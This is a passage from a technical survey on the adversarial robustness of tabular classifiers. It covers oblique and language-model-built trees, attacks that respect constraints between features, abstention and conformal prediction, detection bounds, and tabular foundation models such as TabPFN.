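Trees can estimate $p(x)$ when trained to do so. For example, shuffling each column of a table separately keeps every value realistic but destroys the relations between columns, so a forest trained to tell real rows from shuffled ones has to use those relations. *Adversarial random forests for density estimation and generative modeling* (2022) uses forests to model the joint distribution of a table and generate new rows. ("Adversarial" refers to the training procedure, not to an attacker.) *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) uses forests whose leaves store a distribution for each feature and for the class, which together give a joint distribution.

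Such a model could flag many implausible inputs, but not every contradiction. For example, a leaf might cover connections with 8 to 12 packets and 4,000 to 6,000 bytes, so their average packet sizes range from 333 to 750 bytes. If the model treats the features as independent within that leaf, a record with 12 packets, 4,000 bytes and an average of 700 looks ordinary on each feature, although the average should be 333. Smaller leaves would let fewer of these contradictions through, but they need more data.

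### Tests that combine features

A node can compare features directly if it tests a weighted sum of them:

$$w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d \le t.$$

Researchers call these oblique splits, because they cut the input space at an angle. *Hyperbolic Random Forests* (2023) notes that Breiman's original random forest paper already proposed a version that uses them. Finding the best oblique split is NP-complete, so programs use splits that are good but not necessarily the best.

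Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on which is larger. The single test $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ classifies every input correctly. A tree that reads one feature per node has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps. Cutting $x_1$ into 25 strips, each with its own threshold on $x_2$, takes 49 tests and misclassifies 1% of inputs.

Oblique splits can also help with the exclusive-or, as *Optimizing High-Dimensional Oblique Splits* (2025) shows for versions with many features. In the payments example, if country A is coded as 0 and country B as 1, the test "sum of the two country codes ≤ 0.5" selects the 25 honest payments made in country A with cards from country A. This test scores 14.7 as a first split, whereas both single-feature splits scored 0.

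The evidence for these forests concerns accuracy. *Jacobian Aligned Random Forests* (2025) simulated class boundaries tilted by 15 to 60 degrees from the feature axes. As the tilt grew, Cohen's kappa (agreement with the correct labels beyond chance) fell faster for ordinary random forests and XGBoost than for forests with oblique splits, although all the methods did about equally well at small tilts. These scores do not show how the forests handle deliberately altered inputs.

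Oblique splits could affect robustness either way. A boundary that follows the real one may leave fewer inputs near a harmful step. But if each feature may change by $\varepsilon$, the weighted sum can change by

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|),$$

so an attacker can push on all the features in the sum at once. In the example above, an input with $x_1 - x_2 = 0.05$ crosses the boundary when each feature moves by 0.025.

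Nor would oblique splits make training look for contradictions. On a logarithmic scale, the packet relation is itself a weighted sum:

$$\log(\text{average size}) - \log(\text{bytes}) + \log(\text{packets}) = 0.$$

Two oblique tests, one on each side of zero, could detect the altered record. But every real connection passes both, so neither test would separate any training rows, and both would score 0.

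### Trees built with a language model

Another approach is to let a language model choose the tests, since it has learned something about what the features mean. *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) does this without any data. The language model reads the feature names and descriptions, proposes a split for each feature, such as "glucose > 140" for diabetes, and estimates the probability of each class on either side. The algorithm keeps the split that leaves the classes least mixed, then repeats this on each branch. A branch ends when the estimated probability of one class exceeds 0.9 or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

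The leaf probabilities are then the language model's estimates, not counts of training rows. Carrasco and colleagues found that these estimates tended to be too high when little information was available, which often produced single-node trees. They changed the prompt to include an instruction to avoid overconfidence.

Qiu and colleagues' method, LLMT, combines a language model's knowledge with a few labelled examples. The language model writes short rules and rates its confidence in each. A conventional algorithm then arranges the rules into a tree, starting with those rated highest. Finally, the language model reviews each path and can overrule a leaf's label if its confidence is above 0.7. With two labelled examples per class, LLMT averaged 75.3% accuracy on eight data sets, compared with 63.7% for an ordinary decision tree and 58.7% for XGBoost.

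Each of LLMT's rules still compares one feature with a fixed value, so the tree's prediction can jump when a feature crosses that value, as in any other tree. Language models may also tend to use familiar cutoffs, such as a glucose level of 140 or a body mass index of 30. If many trees in a forest used the same cutoff, one small change could shift them all at once. LLMT's forest version avoids this by splitting the features into separate groups and growing one tree on each, so a change to one feature affects only one vote. Calzavara and colleagues use similar feature partitioning as a defence. LLMT's pseudocode, however, draws random groups, which may overlap. Qiu and colleagues report accuracy, cost and ease of interpretation, but not resistance to altered inputs, which remains unknown.

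*FORESTLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also gives the language model a summary of unlabelled rows, partly to place splits where few inputs lie, which is close to what robust training does. With four labelled examples, its average area under the ROC curve on 13 data sets was 0.79, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary random forest. To predict gallstones, the language model favoured plausible causes such as liver fat and cholesterol, while a random forest trained on the full data relied more on markers of inflammation and liver damage.

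That difference could matter if causes are harder to alter than markers, but Yang and colleagues measure prediction quality, not resistance to altered inputs. They call their method robust to its settings, meaning that its results change little with the depth and number of trees.

In *Talking Trees* (2025), users can also state requirements in words, such as asking the language model for a tree whose prediction moves in only one direction as a given feature rises. This would rule out glitches in that feature, but the loan model already meets this requirement for income and still reverses its prediction after a 600-dollar change.

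### Checking the input separately

A program can check a known relation directly, for example by rejecting records whose average packet size doesn't equal bytes divided by packets. For less obvious relations, a program can search the data for rules. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) learned such rules from network-intrusion and phishing data. Up to 82% of the altered inputs from one standard attack on neural networks broke at least one rule. Moving the altered inputs back to values that obeyed the rules restored 34% of a model's accuracy in one domain.

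An attacker can use the same rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes an attack called CaFA, which first uses the data to collect rules that forbid certain combinations of values. A rule might forbid a record from being both female and a husband, which would have excluded the unlikely pair of census records found by Varshney and colleagues. CaFA then alters the input, and a logic solver checks the result against the rules. If the result breaks a rule, the attack lets some of the features vary and looks for values that satisfy all the rules.

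Some validity checks do not cover relations among features. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool for testing models on altered table rows, and tries it on a gradient-boosted intrusion detector. AURORA gives less weight to altered rows that are far from the original, and also penalizes rows that mark a category column with two values or none. The record with the contradictory average would break neither category rule.

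General anomaly detectors need no rules, but they are a weak substitute for them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* tested two detectors trained only on harmless traffic, an isolation forest and an autoencoder. Both missed most attacks even before an attacker targeted them. When an attacker targeted them with a budget of 0.5, the isolation forest caught 0.5% of attacks and the autoencoder caught 2.9%.

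In *SHIELD-IDS*, Zaman and Shahzad (2026) tested a fuller defence for intrusion detection. An isolation forest first screens out unusual records. The system then replaces each feature with the median of its value and those in the two adjacent columns, and six models vote on the result. The smoothing step is hard to justify because column order is usually arbitrary.

On attacked records, the whole system was 84.5% accurate, compared with 79.5% for an undefended random forest and 86.5% for an undefended support vector machine. All four scores reported for the support vector machine match those of a model that puts every record in the larger class, if that class makes up 86.5% of the test set. If so, a model that always gave the same answer would have been more accurate than the defended system.

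### Attacks that obey the relations

Even a perfect check of known relations can't stop an attacker who changes several features together. A loan's monthly instalment $I$ depends on the amount borrowed $L$, the monthly interest rate $R$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = L\,\frac{R(1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If the loan is lowered to 9,900 dollars and the instalment to 328.82, the record is just as consistent. The model's prediction can still change if it has a threshold at 9,950.

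*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula as one of ten relations in a loan dataset. Its attack starts with many copies of one input and repeatedly combines and alters them, keeping those that do best on three measures: how far they move the model towards the wrong answer, how close they stay to the original, and how nearly they satisfy the relations. An attack counts as successful only if the final record breaks none of the relations.

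The attack succeeded on 97.5% of the loan requests against a neural network and 41.5% against a random forest, although the two models ranked ordinary requests equally well. On botnet traffic, it succeeded on 100% against the network and 5.4% against the forest. The networks were more vulnerable even though they can relate features to one another, which is evidence against the idea that trees are fragile mainly because they can't. However, the attack is a search that can miss successful changes, so both models may be more vulnerable than these figures suggest.

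An older random-forest attack that ignores relations among features found no valid record that fooled the model in the loan, botnet or malware data. A tester who used only that attack and discarded the invalid records would have judged all three forests perfectly robust. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables, also found that ignoring such constraints makes models look more robust than they are.

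Researchers have disagreed about how much protection the relations give. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) used attacks that obeyed the relations. They fooled its models more than 95% of the time, and about half the time when the attacker could control only five randomly chosen features. The paper concluded that data with such relations are as vulnerable as data without them. A year later, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* concluded that the relations make models inherently more robust. The results are compatible because the earlier paper designed its attacks around the relations, while the later one corrected the output of an attack that had ignored them. An attack designed around the relations is the better test of a defence.

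Most studies still don't run such tests. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies. Of these, 38 kept altered values within valid types and ranges, and 33 didn't alter features that an attacker couldn't change. Only 13 did both and also respected relations among features. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) has since applied a version of Simonetto and colleagues' search to networks pretrained on many tables.

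Simonetto and colleagues also tested a defence that gives the model relations as extra features. For selected pairs of important features, they added a column that is 1 if exactly one of the two is at or above its average, and 0 otherwise. This is the exclusive-or again, which a greedy tree may fail to find for itself. When an attacker moves one of the two features past its average, the new column has to change too. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against random forests, with "retraining" meaning that the training data included successful attacks:

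| Data | No defence | Exclusive-or features | Retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 41.5% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.8% |
| Botnet traffic | 5.4% | 6.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Malware | 39.3% | 28.5% | 37.7% | 29.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 31.9% | 21.0% | 22.1% | 15.9% |

The added features reduced the attack's success on three of the four data sets, so giving a forest explicit relations can make it more robust. On malware, these features helped much more than retraining did. On loans, retraining on the original features cut the attack's success rate to 3.9%, so most of the forest's weakness there didn't come from missing relations.

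## How a classifier can abstain, and what limits abstention

A classifier that may abstain has one part that predicts a class and another that decides whether to release the prediction. When it abstains, the case can go to a human expert, a stronger model or a request for more data, the options listed in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025). Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe the second part as a score $g(x)$, such as the model's confidence, with a cutoff $\tau$. The model answers if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Two numbers describe how well this works on a set of ordinary inputs:

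$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inputs answered}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{error among answered cases} = \frac{\text{inputs answered wrongly}}{\text{inputs answered}}.$$

Raising the cutoff lowers coverage and should also lower the error. Suppose a model is right on 80% of inputs. If every correct prediction scored higher than every wrong one, the model could answer 80% of inputs without a mistake. At 90% coverage, its accuracy could be at most 0.8/0.9, or about 89%. Real models do worse because some outcomes are unpredictable and some wrong predictions get high scores. Rabanser and Papernot show that the usual recalibration methods barely help because they rescale the scores but rarely change their order.

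Tree ensembles are good at ranking ordinary inputs by how likely their predictions are to be correct. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) compared methods on 30 tabular datasets in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*. A random forest that answered every case was wrong 13.4% of the time. Averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of cases answered), its error rate on answered cases was 6.3%, compared with 6.6% for gradient boosting and 19.9% for a single decision tree.

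### Chow's rule

The study of abstention began with C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, according to Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. Chow's rule gives the best cutoff when the probabilities are correct. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer cost nothing and an abstention cost $c$. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering costs $1 - p$ on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

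$$1 - p > c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - c.$$

Suppose a wrong loan decision costs a lender 1,000 dollars and a loan officer's review costs 100. Then $c = 0.1$, and the model should abstain whenever its confidence is below 90%. For the applicant with a debt of 18 thousand dollars, the rule gives these decisions:

| Income | Prediction | Estimated chance of error | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
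| above 50 | repayment | 0.07 | answer |
| above 49.8, up to 50 | repayment | 0.35 | abstain |
| above 49.5, up to 49.8 | default | 0.27 | abstain |
| 49.5 or less | default | 0.06 | answer |

So the rule catches the error when the applicant's income drops from 50.4 to 49.8, but misses it at 49.4.

The rule fails because it relies on the model's own estimate of $p$. Suppose an attacker submits 100 altered inputs that the model classifies wrongly with 99% confidence. By the model's estimate, the expected loss from answering is 0.01 per input, a tenth of the loss from abstaining, so it answers all of them. The estimated total loss is 1, but the actual loss is 100, compared with 10 if the model had abstained on all of them. To reject these inputs, the cutoff would have to be above 99%, and the model would then also abstain on every ordinary input below that level.

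### Overlapping classes and unfamiliar inputs

A model might be right to abstain for two reasons. The first is aleatoric uncertainty, which arises when classes overlap. For example, borrowers with the same income and debt sometimes repay and sometimes default, and more data of the same kind would not show which a given borrower will do. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the input is unlike anything in the training data, and which more data could reduce.

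Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, describe a common way to separate the two using several models. Let $p_m$ be the class probabilities from model $m$, and let $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$ be the entropy, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split between two classes. Then

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} p_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}.$$

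The epistemic part is whatever remains after subtracting the average uncertainty of the individual models. It is large when each model is confident but they disagree:

| Predicted probability of repayment | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model gives 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 99%, half give 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Every model gives 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) treats each tree in a random forest as a model. If the trees are deep enough that every leaf contains only one class, each tree gives a probability of 0 or 1, so the aleatoric part is zero and the formula counts all disagreement between trees as unfamiliarity.

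The trees in a boosted model can't be compared in this way, because each one only corrects the trees before it. Haas and Hüllermeier therefore trained ten boosted models, using a random half of the rows for each tree. On their 23 data sets, either kind of uncertainty could be used to identify likely errors, and accuracy changed in a very similar way as more cases were removed. *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) also found that several boosted models were hardly better than one at detecting ordinary errors. But disagreement among the models was much better than total uncertainty at detecting inputs from outside the training domain.

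Those outside inputs were very different from slightly altered ones. Haas and Hüllermeier, for example, took theirs from a dataset about songs and fed them to models trained on subjects such as wine and heart disease. If a small change pushes an input across the thresholds of every model, both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero, as in the last row of the table.

### Separately trained models that must agree

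In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) use disagreement between models to decide when to abstain. They train several models that differ only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed or which single row is left out of the training data. The models vote, and the ensemble abstains if a statistical test shows that the winner's lead over the runner-up could plausibly be due to chance.

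With ten models and a 5% significance level, a vote of 9 to 1 is enough for the ensemble to make a prediction, because ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly only 2% of the time. For a vote of 8 to 2 the figure is 11%, so the ensemble abstains.

The guarantee concerns the class that most models trained this way would predict. For any input, the chance that the ensemble answers with a different class is at most the significance level, provided its models were trained independently with the same procedure. On seven data sets, ensembles of ten neural networks never gave conflicting answers after retraining, and their abstention rates were mostly between 1% and 5%.

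This makes predictions consistent, but they can still be wrong. For example, an income threshold of 50 perfectly separates the ten borrowers. If we train ten models that split on income, each without a different borrower, their thresholds all lie between 49.85 and 50.15. A borrower who earns 50.2 and will repay gets ten votes for repayment. If the same borrower's income drops by 400 dollars to 49.8, all ten votes change to default, and the ensemble predicts default instead of abstaining.

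### Distance from the training data

Another design abstains on inputs that are too far from the training rows. For example, it can measure the distance to the nearest few rows and set the cutoff so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. This controls coverage on ordinary inputs from the same source, but doesn't bound the error rate among the inputs it answers.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested such rules by removing one class from the training data and checking how often each rule abstained on inputs from that class. All the rules accepted 95% of inputs from the remaining classes.

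| Basis for abstaining | Unseen-class inputs on which it abstains |
|---|---|
| Their own fuzzy tree | 36.5% |
| Distance to the nearest training rows | 31.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance (adjusts for the spread of each class) | 30.7% |
| Isolation forest | 25.5% |
| Uncertainty of the predicted probabilities | 4.0% |

Even the best rule accepted almost two thirds of the inputs from a class absent from the training data. In the CIC-IDS2017 study, rejecting low-confidence predictions also left most unseen port scans undetected.

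The fuzzy tree also replaces each sharp threshold with a ramp. Training finds the best threshold for each of many random samples of the rows, centres the ramp on the median of these thresholds, and widens it if they vary between samples. An input on the ramp goes partly left and partly right. If a value falls well outside the node's training range, the rule loses its weight, and the tree assigns that weight to "don't know".

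Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez prove a limit on how fast the output can change, as long as the rules don't conflict too strongly. But the limit is looser for steep ramps, and a ramp is steep where the samples agree on a threshold. In the borrower example the samples would agree closely, so a drop of a few hundred dollars could still reverse the prediction. The tree was also less accurate than a random forest (83.2% against 86.6%) and was not tested on altered inputs.

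A rule that abstains on inputs far from the training data can also abstain unnecessarily. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) used a function whose values repeat at regular intervals. The training data and the repeating pattern together determined the answer for 56.3% of the distant inputs, but a distance rule abstained on all of them. An ensemble of six neural networks was wrong on these inputs, and the networks' predictions differed far too little to reveal the size of the error.

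An input with small changes usually stays close to the training data, so comparing feature values can fail to flag it. The leaf-combination score avoids this problem by comparing leaves instead.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every class that remains plausible. A classifier can answer when the set contains exactly one class and abstain otherwise. Split conformal prediction, a widely used way to build such sets, keeps $n$ labelled rows out of training and gives each a score, for instance one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct class. To be right at least a share $1 - \alpha$ of the time, it takes the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom as its cutoff $q$. The set for a new input is

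$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr[\,Y \in C(X)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the $n$ rows, its score is equally likely to take any position among all $n + 1$. The model can be badly wrong and the guarantee still holds, but the sets become larger. (The literature also calls the share of sets that contain the right class "coverage".)

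With 99 rows and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score. If this is 0.8 for the loan model, a set includes every class with a probability of at least 20%. An income above 50 then gives the set {repayment}, incomes from 49.5 to 50 give both classes, and lower incomes give {default}. For these inputs, the decisions match Chow's rule, including the wrong answer at 49.4. As with calibration, the guarantee doesn't cover inputs an attacker chooses.

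Even without an attacker, the 90% guarantee is an average over all sets. A set that contains both classes is always right, so if half the sets contain both, all the permitted errors may fall on the other half. The error rate among answered cases could then be 20%.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez applied conformal prediction to a small neural network on the 30 tables, aiming for sets that contain the right class 90% of the time. The sets contained it 95.2% of the time, but they were the largest of any method tested. The fuzzy tree's sets contained the right class 92% of the time, and 74% of them had a single class, but the fuzzy tree has no formal guarantee.

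### Abstaining when certification fails

The designs above abstain based on how confident or unusual a prediction is. A model can instead abstain whenever a small change to its input could alter its prediction. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) analyses a version that abstains if it finds a differently classified input within $\varepsilon/2$ of the one it receives.

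Suppose the underlying classifier gives the right answer everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of an ordinary input $x$. Then the version that may abstain answers $x$ correctly, and it either answers correctly or abstains on every altered copy within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. To see why, suppose it gave a wrong answer for a copy $\hat x$. The underlying classifier would then have to give the same wrong class to every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$. But that point is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right.

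With a search distance of 500 dollars, the loan model makes a prediction for the applicant with an income of 50.4, because the prediction stays the same down to 49.9. If someone lowers the income to 49.4, the model abstains despite its 94% confidence, because the search reaches 49.9, where the model predicts repayment instead of default. The drawback is that the model also abstains on every honest applicant with a debt of 18 and an income between about 49.3 and 50.3.

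Tree ensembles suit this design because Kantchelian and colleagues' program can do the search exactly. For large models, Chen and colleagues' faster bound can replace the exact search. When the bound is too conservative, the model abstains unnecessarily but doesn't give an uncertified answer.

Tramèr's theorem also applies to Andriushchenko and Hein's robust trees for handwritten 2s and 6s, which have a 3.8% error when each pixel can change by up to 0.3. If the trees abstain whenever certification at 0.3 fails, then for at least 96.2% of images they classify the original correctly and never give a wrong answer after changes of up to 0.6 per pixel. This requires the option to abstain, because changes of up to 0.5 can turn any 2 or 6 into the same uniform grey image, and a classifier that must label that image will be wrong for one of the two digits.

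Certified results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, closely match the theorem. Tramèr cites a classifier with a certified accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 in each colour value. The theorem implies that a version that can abstain would reach 39% for changes of up to 8/255. Other researchers had independently built a detector that reached 37%.

### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

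Tramèr also proves the converse, which limits what any abstention rule can achieve against small changes. Suppose a detector classifies an ordinary input correctly, and either classifies correctly or abstains on every altered copy within $\varepsilon$. It can then be turned into a classifier that never abstains and classifies every altered copy within $\varepsilon/2$ correctly.

The new classifier repeats the detector's answer if there is one. If the detector abstains on $\hat x$, the classifier searches for any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that the detector answers, and uses that answer. The search always succeeds because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. Any input it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, so the detector's answer there must be correct. In the loan example, the detector abstains at an income of 49.9. The only incomes within 500 dollars that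 it answers are just above 50.3, and its answer for all of them is "repayment".

Error-correcting codes have the same property, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The search may be far too slow to use on a neural network, but it needs no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, so a claim of excellent detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of excellent robust classification.

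He applied this test to 14 published detectors for images. The reported results for 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for input changes of up to 2.9 in straight-line distance, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy for changes of up to 1.45 without abstention. The best known classifier reached 30% at 1.45. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that ignored the detector, as has the leaf-combination score.

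For a context-aware model, abstaining therefore can't replace classifying correctly. Abstention at most doubles the budget within which the model is reliable. If the model reliably either answers correctly or abstains within a budget of 1,000 dollars, it already contains enough information to classify correctly within 500 dollars.

### Attackers who know the rule

Detectors usually perform worse against attackers who take them into account. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a 2017 study that got past all ten of the proposed detectors it examined. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), an image detector caught 97% to 98% of altered images in ordinary tests, but 84% to 90% when the attack was designed to reduce the warning signs the detector looks for. That attacker knew how the detector worked but not the secret string of bits it used, so the figures don't cover an attacker who learns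 the secret.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, ask whether a defender with limited computing power can always detect such attacks. Their attacker may submit any inputs, not just slightly altered ones. They prove that every classification task that is easy enough to learn has a single attack that defeats every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's resources, a single defence that withstands every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources, or both.

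They also construct a task on which no such defender can abstain reliably. Each input contains a public encryption key, a label in plain text and the correct label in encrypted form. In ordinary inputs the two labels match, so a model can learn to read the plain one. An attacker submits inputs with a random plain label. Without the secret key, a defender can neither find the correct label nor tell whether the two labels match.

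Few real tables contain encrypted labels, and the theorem doesn't identify which tasks have a defence. The defence it guarantees can also be weak. With one choice of constants, the theorem guarantees only that the model is either wrong on at most 25% of the attack inputs or flags them at a rate at least 0.005 percentage points different from the ordinary rate.

### Learning to abstain on arbitrary inputs

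Goldwasser and colleagues obtain a much stronger guarantee by giving the learner all the unlabeled test inputs before it decides where to abstain. The guarantee holds even if an attacker with unlimited computing power knows the trained classifier and replaces any number of those inputs with anything.

The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier $h$. It then looks for another classifier of the same type that agrees with $h$ on every training row but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two disagree and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining test inputs. When it stops, $h$ is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs it still answers. The correct rule is one of the candidates, so if $h$ were wrong more often, the search would have found a classifier that disagrees with it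 and continued.

With $n$ training rows and $n$ test inputs, errors on the test inputs and abstentions on the original, unaltered ones are each at most a share

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way. For $d = 10$ and 100,000 rows, the bound is about 6%. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, $d$ is at least 1,000, because such a tree can give any labels to 1,000 borrowers with different incomes. The bound is then at least 59%, which is useless. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that no algorithm can improve on the square root of $d/n$ in general, apart from constants and logarithms.

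The proof assumes that some classifier of the chosen type is always right, even on altered inputs. If the best such classifier is wrong 2% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors and unnecessary abstentions stay below 5%. The proof also assumes that two people with identical records have the same correct answer, so the theorem doesn't help if someone falsifies a good borrower's record until it matches a defaulter's.

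In one experiment, an attacker found a misclassified image of each of eight handwritten letters and submitted 3,000 barely altered copies of each. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a second model to tell training images from test images, and abstained on images that were clearly from the test set. This kept both errors and unnecessary abstentions low for a random forest and a neural network. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain but doesn't use the test set, failed on the copies. The attack was detectable because it repeated nearly identical images. A single altered loan application among 100,000 would not stand out, and the guarantee allows thousands of errors in a set of that size.

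Many systems must also answer each input as it arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) describes this setting, in which an attacker can insert inputs into a stream of ordinary ones. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) explains that the learner then has neither a clean training set nor a batch of test inputs to compare.

*Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that keeps track of all the classifiers that fit the labels so far. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain if the label were yes and if it were no. If a lot would remain either way, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave more uncertainty, so every mistake removes at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty.

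If the learner knows how ordinary inputs are distributed and $d = 10$, it makes at most 480 mistakes in a million rounds, however many inputs the attacker inserts. On average it abstains on at most two ordinary inputs. If the learner doesn't know the distribution but the attacker chooses the inserted inputs in advance, the learner can keep both mistakes and unnecessary abstentions to roughly $\sqrt{dT}$ over $T$ rounds. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do better on both in general. These results again assume that some classifier of the chosen type is always right. The learner must also find out the true labels, though a version for the second case needs them only for inputs on which it makes a prediction.

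### Attackers who want the model to abstain

Blanchard and colleagues do not penalize abstaining on an inserted input. Under Tramèr's definition and the one in *Playing it Safe* (2019), abstaining on an altered input also carries no penalty. This makes sense if the attacker wants a wrong answer, but an attacker may also want to overload the people who handle the abstentions.

Suppose a lender gets 10,000 applications a day, its model abstains on 1% of them, and its officers can review 200. An attacker who sends another 1,000 applications with incomes near 49.8 raises the number to review from 100 to 1,100. Goldwasser and colleagues' theory guarantees only that the abstention rate across all inputs is at most the ordinary rate plus the attacker's share of inputs, or about 10% here. It protects honest applicants from extra abstentions, but the 100 who need a review now share the queue with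 1,000 fakes. If the officers pick cases at random, fewer than one in five of those honest applicants get a decision that day.

Chow's rule treats the cost of an abstention as fixed, but that cost rises as the review queue grows. If the cost of a review rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the model answers under the rule whenever its confidence is at least 60%. The applicant whose income has dropped from 50.4 to 49.8 then no longer reaches an officer, because the model is 73% confident that the applicant will default.

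## Models that judge an input against labelled examples

A tabular foundation model uses labelled rows when it makes a prediction, whereas a tree ensemble no longer needs them once it is trained. To assess a loan applicant, a lender gives the model a table of past borrowers with known outcomes and adds the applicant as a row without a label, called the query. The model returns a probability for each class. Its weights stay the same from one table to the next, so a new task needs only a new table.

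TabPFN and TabICL are two leading models of this kind. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version that accepts up to a million labelled rows and 6,000 features. Its strongest variant ranks first of 89 methods on the TabArena benchmark. Neural networks tuned for each table still did better on very large tables, and on rows from later dates or from groups absent from the labelled data, such as a new hospital.

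### Learning from invented tables

Developers train these networks mostly on invented tables, millions of them. To make one, a program draws a random causal model in which some quantities depend on others, generates rows from it and picks one quantity as the label. It then hides some labels, and the network has to predict them from the remaining rows. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, write the quantity that training minimises as

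$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log g_W(y \mid x, D)\right],$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x$ the query, $y$ its label and $g_W$ the probability that a network with weights $W$ gives to that label. The lowest possible value belongs to a network that outputs

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi.$$

Each $\phi$ is one way the table could have arisen. The formula averages the predictions from every $\phi$, giving more weight to each $\phi$ that fits the labelled rows well and that the program draws often. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* that the model's uncertainty therefore depends on which tables its developers chose to invent. A real network only approximates this average. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026), the network's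 weights hold a general procedure for predicting, not an explicit list of explanations with their probabilities.

Both models are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Their main operation is attention, which combines information from many items and gives more weight to those with higher learned similarity scores. Version 2 of TabPFN treats every cell of the table as an item. Its layers alternate between attention among cells in the same column and attention among cells in the same row. TabICL first compresses each row into a single list of numbers and then applies attention across rows.

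Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined how each network arrives at its answer. In TabPFN, the prediction closely follows a weighted vote at one late layer:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_j a_j\, \mathbf{1}\{y_j = y\}, \qquad \sum_j a_j = 1,$$

where $a_j$ is the attention that the query gives to labelled row $j$. When they made all the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what always predicting the most common class would achieve. TabICL behaves differently. It acts as if it averaged the internal representations of each class's rows and chose the class with the nearest average.

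### Two rules that fit the same borrowers

Averaging over explanations might make a model behave better after a small input change. Among the ten borrowers, an income threshold of 50 separates repayment from default perfectly, while a debt threshold of 20 classifies nine correctly. A new applicant earns 50.4, owes 8 and will repay. If the recorded income drops to 49.4, a tree that split on income predicts default. An average over explanations also gives some weight to the debt rule, which still predicts repayment.

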